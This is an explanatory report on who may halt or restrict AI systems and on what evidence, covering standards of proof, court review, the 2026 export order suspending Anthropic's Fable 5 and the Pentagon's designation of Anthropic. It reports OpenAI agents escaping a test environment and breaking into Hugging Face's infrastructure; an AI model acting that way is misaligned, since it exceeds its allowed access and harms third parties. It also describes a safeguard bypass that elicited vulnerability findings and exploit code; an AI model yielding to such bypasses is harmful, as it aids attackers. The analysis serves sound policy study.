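# Who should be able to halt or restrict AI systems, and on what evidence

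## What a power to halt an AI system consists of

A halting power is the legal or practical ability to stop, recall, delay or restrict the deployment of an AI system. Deployment means making a system available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the organisation that built it. Governments have long held similar powers over aircraft, railways and oil rigs, but their powers over AI are newer and more limited. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system.

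In the typical case, millions of people use a model, someone reports that it is dangerous, and somebody has to decide whether to shut it down. This happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its model Claude Fable 5 and the company took it down for everyone. Shortly afterwards, in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Axios concluded that the United States could now stop a leading model but had no clear answer about who should decide to do so or on what evidence. People also disagree about whether a government should have this power, since officials could use it against companies they dislike.

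### Holder, trigger, proof, procedure, review

Any power to halt an AI system has five parts. The holder is the person or body that can use it. The trigger is the fact or finding that must exist before the holder may act, for instance that a model helps amateurs break into computer networks. The standard of proof is how sure the holder must be of that fact. Procedure is what the holder must give the company when using the power, such as notice of the complaint, a hearing and written reasons. Review is what can happen after the order, such as an appeal to a court, the order's expiry, or compensation if the system turns out to be harmless.

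Perez starts from the red button beside an escalator, which has almost none of this apparatus. Anyone present may press it without permission, and the danger is obvious. Even so, people may not press it when they should. In February 2026, riders at a station outside Boston walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason can also hurt people, because the steps stop at once.

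The power used to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 was much more elaborate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, held it under a statute and used it within days of the second of two crashes, on preliminary evidence and before anyone had established the cause. The FAA issued an emergency order, which takes effect before the companies it binds have been heard, and set no expiry date. Airlines could fly the aircraft again only after completing the fixes that the FAA specified in November 2020, twenty months after the grounding. Perez points out that AI governance has no equivalent rules for switching a system back on.

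The power to halt an AI system requires the authority to stop it as well as the technical means. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button or something similar, but Perez objects that it leaves open who may order a halt and on what evidence. Perez also had language models from two rival laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. The missing element was mostly legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly technical capacity for vehicles and robots. The 80% figure probably overestimates how often dangerous systems keep running, since a system halted before it did any damage is unlikely to enter a database of harms.

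### From blocking one capability to a full recall

A halt can be narrower than switching a model off. For example, a developer or regulator can block a single capability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that screen each request, which sent questions touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A restriction can also apply to a class of users. Anthropic released the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Restricting access by user works only if the company can tell its users apart.

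A regulator can also demand a change and leave the system in service. When the US road-safety regulator recalled some two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the recall consisted of a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. A regulator can also forbid a company to use a technology. A 2024 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, bans the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected for the system and any models derived from them. In 2021, the FTC had ordered another company, Everalbum, to delete a face-recognition model it had trained on its users' photographs without proper consent. A full recall withdraws a system from all users but, unlike deletion, allows it to be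 brought back.

The timing of a halt matters as much as its breadth. If a regulator delays a release, no customer loses anything they already rely on, but the evidence can come only from tests and forecasts. A recall can draw on evidence of what the system has done since release, but it cuts off people who have built their work around the system, and some of the harm may already have happened.

The burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, may also depend on the kind of power. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US federal agencies act, the burden falls on whoever proposes the order unless another statute provides otherwise. An agency seeking a recall would therefore have to make its case, whereas under a law requiring approval before release, the company would normally have to do so.

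Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, doubts that the main check should happen at release. She told Axios that companies have such strong incentives to launch fast that any test or approval before release would face pressure to finish quickly. An unreleased model may also leak, or insiders may misuse it. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. A halting power based on that idea would have to cover internal use as well as sales.

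### The ladder of proof

American law has several standards of proof. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026), the government generally needs less proof for a lighter intrusion. A police officer may pat down someone's outer clothing on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts that the officer can state, not just a hunch. An arrest requires probable cause, a fair probability of crime. Ordinary civil suits require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a claim is more than 50% likely to be true. Clear and convincing evidence means that a fact is highly probable, and courts require it before, for example, a state may end a parent's rights over a child. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

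None of these phrases has an official number, so researchers have asked judges to assign one. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) surveyed every federal judge and got between 164 and 175 usable answers for each phrase. For *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, answered a similar questionnaire between 2007 and 2012.

| Standard of proof | Average in McCauliff | Average in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
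|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% |

The usual rule of thumb for proof beyond a reasonable doubt is about 95%, a little above the judges' average, though 21 of McCauliff's 171 judges answered 100%. Judges disagreed a good deal, especially about the lower standards. In the later survey, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 22.5 percentage points for reasonable suspicion and 5.4 for preponderance. If a statute let an agency halt a model on "reasonable suspicion", the practical meaning of that standard would depend heavily on which judge heard the case.

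Each rung reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let H be the loss from leaving a dangerous system running, C the loss from halting a harmless one, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Halting has the lower expected loss when pH exceeds (1 − p)C, that is, when p is greater than C/(C + H). If the losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, the civil standard. A threshold of 95% makes sense if halting a harmless system is nineteen times as bad as leaving a dangerous one running, which is roughly how criminal courts weigh convicting an innocent person against acquitting a guilty one. If leaving a dangerous system running is nine times as bad as halting a harmless one, the threshold falls to 10%, below every rung in the table. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether there is enough proof to halt it, because one is more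 worried about a catastrophe and the other about wrongly putting a company out of business.

The percentages measure confidence that the trigger has occurred, and the trigger may itself be a risk. Suppose a law allowed a halt wherever a model creates at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass casualties, and set the standard of proof at preponderance of the evidence. The holder of the power would need to think it more likely than not that the risk is that large, but would not need to think a disaster likely. Legislators can therefore make a power easier or harder to use by changing only the trigger, and a proposal with a demanding standard of proof may still make a halt easy to order.

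### What a court checks afterwards

The ladder governs how sure the agency must be, while the standards of review govern how far a court may later second-guess the agency. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Congress used the phrase "substantial evidence" for both.

The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two uses of "substantial evidence" in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from working with investment advisers, and he argued that such a severe sanction required clear and convincing evidence. The Court held instead that Congress, in requiring agency sanctions to be in accordance with substantial evidence, meant that the agency should weigh both sides and decide by a preponderance of the evidence. The same words set a lower standard for a judge who later reviews the decision. The judge does not reweigh the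 evidence and checks only whether there is enough that a reasonable mind might accept the conclusion. The Court described that amount as "more than a mere scintilla" in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019).

Suppose an agency is 55% confident that a model meets the trigger, but a judge reading the same file would be only 40% confident. The agency has met its standard of proof, and the judge must uphold the finding if a reasonable person could have reached it. Several judges who answered McCauliff's questionnaire objected that review standards are not burdens of proof and should not have been included.

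Substantial-evidence review applies mainly where a statute requires a formal hearing on the record. Most other agency decisions face the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* sets out. An agency fails the test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend, gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges are sometimes especially deferential to technical predictions, which would include many findings about a model's dangers. But they assess the agency only on the reasons it gave. Written reasons therefore matter, because a court will typically cancel an inadequately explained decision or send it back to the agency.

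Winning in court does not necessarily end a halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked it, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction had covered only the first order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An expiry date or a right to compensation addresses such losses more directly than an appeal does.

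### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether an order can halt an AI system depends on where the model's weights are. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and handles users' requests over the internet, so it can cut off access within hours. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so copies end up on machines it does not control, and ordering the developer to halt the model does not stop those copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore treats shutdown as relatively straightforward only while an AI system remains inside data centres, and includes ways of preventing its spread among the measures an emergency would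 require.

Even a hosted model can be halted only if someone knows which model to halt. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

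Once a model's weights are public, a regulator can still put pressure on intermediaries. Perez gives an older example from the web: in 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could have to remove links from searches for a person's name even where the linked page was lawful and stayed online. A comparable order could make model-sharing sites and cloud companies drop an open-weight model, which would make it harder to find and run but would not affect copies already on private machines. A regulator could also order known owners to delete their copies, but outsiders cannot easily confirm the deletion. In the Everalbum case, the FTC relied on the company's sworn statement.

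A halt on an open-weight model is fully effective only if it comes before publication. Whoever holds the power to halt must therefore decide from test results and forecasts, without a record of misuse. They can correct a mistaken delay by letting the developer publish later, but they cannot correct a mistaken release.

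## The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to the models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone. Because the models were hosted, it could switch them off within hours of an order. The department withdrew the order eighteen days after issuing it. The United States already used export controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China, but Rozenshtein notes that it had never used them to control access to an AI model.

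### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners. According to Lawfare, an official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release and that Anthropic had declined.

The warning that led to the order reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reported that the company took its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos rollout because large US banks planned to use the model. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, five other companies also raised concerns. Amazon's warning is more credible than one from a company that only competes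 with Anthropic, because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic had to withdraw its best model. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, and it went to a cabinet secretary even though the Commerce Department has a unit for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official says the government spent hours early that day trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Decoder instead reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm.

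Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly restored access. He wrote that his department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled item ends up with the wrong people. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable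 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its releases, and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

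### The letter and the law behind it

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the executive branch broad authority over exports of "dual-use" items, civilian goods and technologies that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether their product is on it. The Biden administration issued a rule to add the weights of advanced AI models to that list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

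An "is informed" letter lets BIS act without the list by privately telling one company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement binds the company at once, and BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or take comments. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says they normally concern specific buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and describes the breadth of the Anthropic letter as unprecedented. Lutnick required a licence for any destination and for any "foreign person", meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, gave no reasons and set no expiry date.

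The deemed-export rule extended the order to people inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, letting an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco read controlled source code counts as exporting it to India.

On paper, the order was a licence requirement for foreigners, and Americans could go on using both models. It became a full recall only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order was an odd remedy for a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, because even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could still have exploited the flaw.

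Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order nevertheless covered every country, and that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision, Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

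On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked what facts supported a finding of military-intelligence risk, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

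Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. His explanation describes how BIS handles such letters in general, but it does not settle whether the Commerce Department could skip the process in section 4817 after citing that section as a basis for the order.

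### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic may or may not be exporting something when someone in Toronto, or a Canadian in Texas, sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets a response. That depends on what the Commerce Department was controlling.

The government's easiest case is model weights. Rozenshtein treats them as the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them would probably be a deemed export. But a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some the company would need to repair the safeguards, and not ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

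To reach ordinary users, the department would have to treat access to the running model as an export. The Harvard essay argues that the department's own past positions count against this. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that a release has to reveal the underlying technology and that "potential access" to technology is not enough. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A user of Fable 5 sees its answers, not its weights, architecture or source code. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreign remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

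The department's best reply is that access alone may transfer some of what export controls are meant to protect, through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make model access one. The comparison is stronger for foreigners inside the United States, whom the deemed-export rule covers, than for users abroad.

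Rozenshtein raises another theory, that the model's answers could themselves be exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps a foreign user build such a tool could therefore be an export, since the user clearly receives it. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build. The theory also seems to justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to block those answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

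Some export lawyers think the government had a stronger case. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls it persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good reason why Congress might want such a power, but the definitions in the regulations are narrower. Under those definitions, the department seems to have had a reasonable claim over employees who handle the weights, a weak one over foreign users inside the United States, and an uncertain one over users abroad.

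### Why no court decided

Anyone who thought the department had misread its own rules would have had trouble getting a judge to rule that it had. Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on notice and comment, formal hearings and judicial review. The "arbitrary and capricious" test therefore does not apply, and neither does the rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order.

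A challenger can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard that claim is to win. The department had put a spinning company in Xinjiang on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers, for using forced labour. The company argued that the Act's provision on the list covers threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, not human rights. The court refused to block the listing. A challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, so an ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. Judges also owe the agency extra deference on national security. The court cited a catch-all clause that lets the Commerce Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not forbid, and Lutnick could have invoked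 the same clause. A challenge to the Fable 5 order could therefore fail even if the judge thought the department had probably misread "export".

The *Changji* ruling weakens two other arguments that critics of the order might make. The company argued that a pending bill on human rights proved that the existing Act did not cover human rights, and the court rejected that inference. A court might reject the same inference from the Remote Access Security Act. The company also relied on BIS's own rule for the Entity List, which requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", a standard close to the reasonable suspicion a police officer needs for a pat-down. The court doubted that breaking such a rule could ever count as acting beyond the agency's powers. If so, a company can do little to enforce a standard of proof that BIS adopts for itself, and only Congress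 can make one binding. The appeal did not reach the company's due process claim.

The first legal challenge to the Fable 5 order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for drafting court documents. Its Canadian developers work from Canada, so the order applied to them. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, asking the court to cancel the order and describing its losses as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. It also argued that the models' output was informational material, which Congress protects from control under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The department rescinded the order before the judge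 ruled on any of these arguments, and Legion then voluntarily dropped the case, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court had rejected another attempt to get new powers out of an old statute. Six justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA, which dates from 1977, did not allow the President to impose tariffs. The statute lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the majority concluded that this word did not include the power to tax. Critics of the Fable 5 order can make a similar argument about "export" and "release". They can also point out that no administration had used export controls this way before, since a lack of precedent weighed against the tariffs.

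The comparison has limits. Only three of the six justices relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims an extraordinary power. Those three wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes or foreign affairs. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Both groups were considering taxation, a power the Constitution gives to Congress, whereas restricting exports is the central purpose of the Export Control Reform Act. IEEPA's list of powers also includes prohibiting exports, which the Court did not dispute. The tariff challengers also did not have to meet the demanding *ultra vires* test. The ruling helps someone who argues that a chatbot's answer is not an export, but it does not cast doubt on the Act itself.

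### Two accounts of the bypass

The government has given its version mainly through David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and through Kessler's testimony. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported Sacks's post on X the day after the order. Anthropic gave its version in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the models returned.

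| | The government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened up | Dangerous cyber capabilities, which Sacks compared to a working cyber weapon | A few minor software flaws that other public models also find |
| What happened before the order | Officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and chief executive Dario Amodei refused | The bypass was narrow and did not justify a recall |
| Evidence | The government's own evaluation of the risk | Officials gave only verbal evidence of one possible bypass |
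| Why the order came | A last resort, issued "reluctantly" | Probably a misunderstanding |

The two sides roughly agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing that a vulnerability could be exploited. They disagree about how much this would help an attacker.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also ran eight models on the exploit demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced it. Officials had already heard a version of this argument on 12 June, but a source told Fortune (2026) that they still believed the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

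The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a technique that gets past the safeguards on easy tasks might also work on hard ones, where Fable 5's underlying model is better than its rivals. Anthropic denies that it does. The company had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. In its view, the bypass only let through requests within this safety margin, for routine defensive work, and exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said much the same in a LinkedIn post reported by The Decoder, calling the response wildly disproportionate and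 the technique one that defenders use. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

When Anthropic complained that the evidence was only verbal, it meant that the government had shown it nothing in writing. But by the evening of 12 June the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it knew roughly what the accusation was. It did not know whether officials had other evidence.

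The government has not shown that they did. At the hearing, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a hole in them, and CAISI may have formed its view only after the order. But if the order did rest on a CAISI evaluation, the department could answer much of the criticism by publishing it, or at least by giving it to the company and Congress.

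Two other possible reasons for the order are equally uncertain. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays a report that the government suspected Chinese access to Mythos. This would fit the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited much better than Amazon's findings do. But the report gave no basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays another report, that a UK government tester had spoken days earlier of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. That would have been far more serious than what Amazon found. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

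Politics may also have played a part. According to The Decoder, a source told Axios that the escalation may have had less to do with the security risk than with the wider relationship between the company and the government, and that officials resented a "lack of seriousness" in Anthropic's handling of the release. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. This doesn't prove that the security concern was a pretext, since officials can dislike a company and still be right about its product. But without published evidence, nobody outside the government can rule out a pretext.

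Anthropic fixed the reported flaw by working with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other techniques, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The fix gives some support to Sacks's claim that Anthropic could have acted sooner, but Anthropic maintains that the flaw was too minor to be urgent.

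### Halting first and checking later

The best argument for the order is that some mistakes are permanent. If Fable 5 really had given hostile hackers abilities they lacked, the government could not have taken those abilities back by recalling the model a month later. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that "you can't un-export a capability". The government can, however, end a mistaken halt by lifting it. As Loveless puts the case, the cautious course is therefore to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

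The expected-loss rule quantifies this argument. Suppose an eighteen-day halt costs Anthropic and its customers $1 billion, and leaving a dangerous model running would lead to attacks costing $50 billion. The rule then favors halting whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A single credible report from a company with Amazon's expertise could easily justify that much suspicion. Officials would have no reason to wait for proof, and a 90-minute deadline would look less absurd.

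The same rule also supports the best argument against the order. The relevant loss is the damage that a halt would prevent, and a halt prevents very little if attackers can do the same things with other models. If they could cause $49 billion of the $50 billion in damage anyway, halting Fable 5 would prevent only $1 billion, and the threshold would rise from 2% to 50%. Anthropic's comparison across models was therefore very important to its defence, so it was unfortunate that officials dismissed it within an afternoon.

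Hoefer describes these as two theories of control. Under the first, the government acts when a model adds to what an adversary could already do. Under the second, broader theory, a sensitive capability is enough, regardless of what other models can do. He thinks the broader theory is stronger than its critics admit, since a government that waits for proof that a capability is new may act too late. It is also easier to apply, because judging what a model adds requires up-to-date knowledge of every other model. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive, so the broader theory would allow the government to halt almost any of them.

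The order is hardest to defend on grounds of consistency. As Anthropic argued, a rule that a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would halt nearly all new frontier models, because every provider's safeguards have such weaknesses. The government evidently did not want that, and Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. It was therefore either holding one company to a standard it would not apply to others, or relying on some further fact about Fable 5 that it did not disclose.

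The halt also harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to find and fix vulnerabilities, even though it was available only to vetted users and had fewer safeguards to bypass in the first place. Moussouris called the order an own goal for national security, and Axios reported that the loss set back the cyber defences of allied countries.

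Most of these problems came from how the department used its power, and it could have avoided some of them without acting more slowly. An immediate order limited to the reported behaviour would have let Anthropic keep the rest of Fable 5 running while it built a new classifier. If the department had given written reasons within a few days, the company would have known what to fix. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments if Congress creates a transparent and fair process. Kessler, however, told the House committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to developers who did not follow the voluntary testing arrangements in the President's executive order of 2 June.

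## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

The suspicion that the June export order was political came in large part from an earlier dispute. In February and March 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shut Anthropic out of military work because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. President Trump also told every other federal agency to stop using them. These measures restricted use by the government and its contractors, but the public could still use Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts, which examined the government's reasons and reached opposite results.

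### Two usage limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

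In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that legislators never anticipated. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

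He said this at a meeting on 24 February, where he gave Anthropic until 5pm on Friday 27 February to accept the new terms. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

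At 3:47pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, his post would have barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems.

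He signed a second designation the same day under section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that challenges under that statute go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the three measures on 26 March while the case before her continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic.

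### A four-page memorandum

Lin decided the case on summary judgment, without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, after both social media posts.

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its limits. He called Claude a black box that might contain hidden backdoors. He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

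The technical part of this argument failed in court. Anthropic's executives gave unrebutted evidence that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on military systems. A deployed copy does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it replaces the old one. Michael had in effect treated Claude as a model hosted by Anthropic.

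The government stopped defending the claim about shutdowns and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that many military software suppliers could try the same thing. The only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

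### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for criticising it. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then show that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

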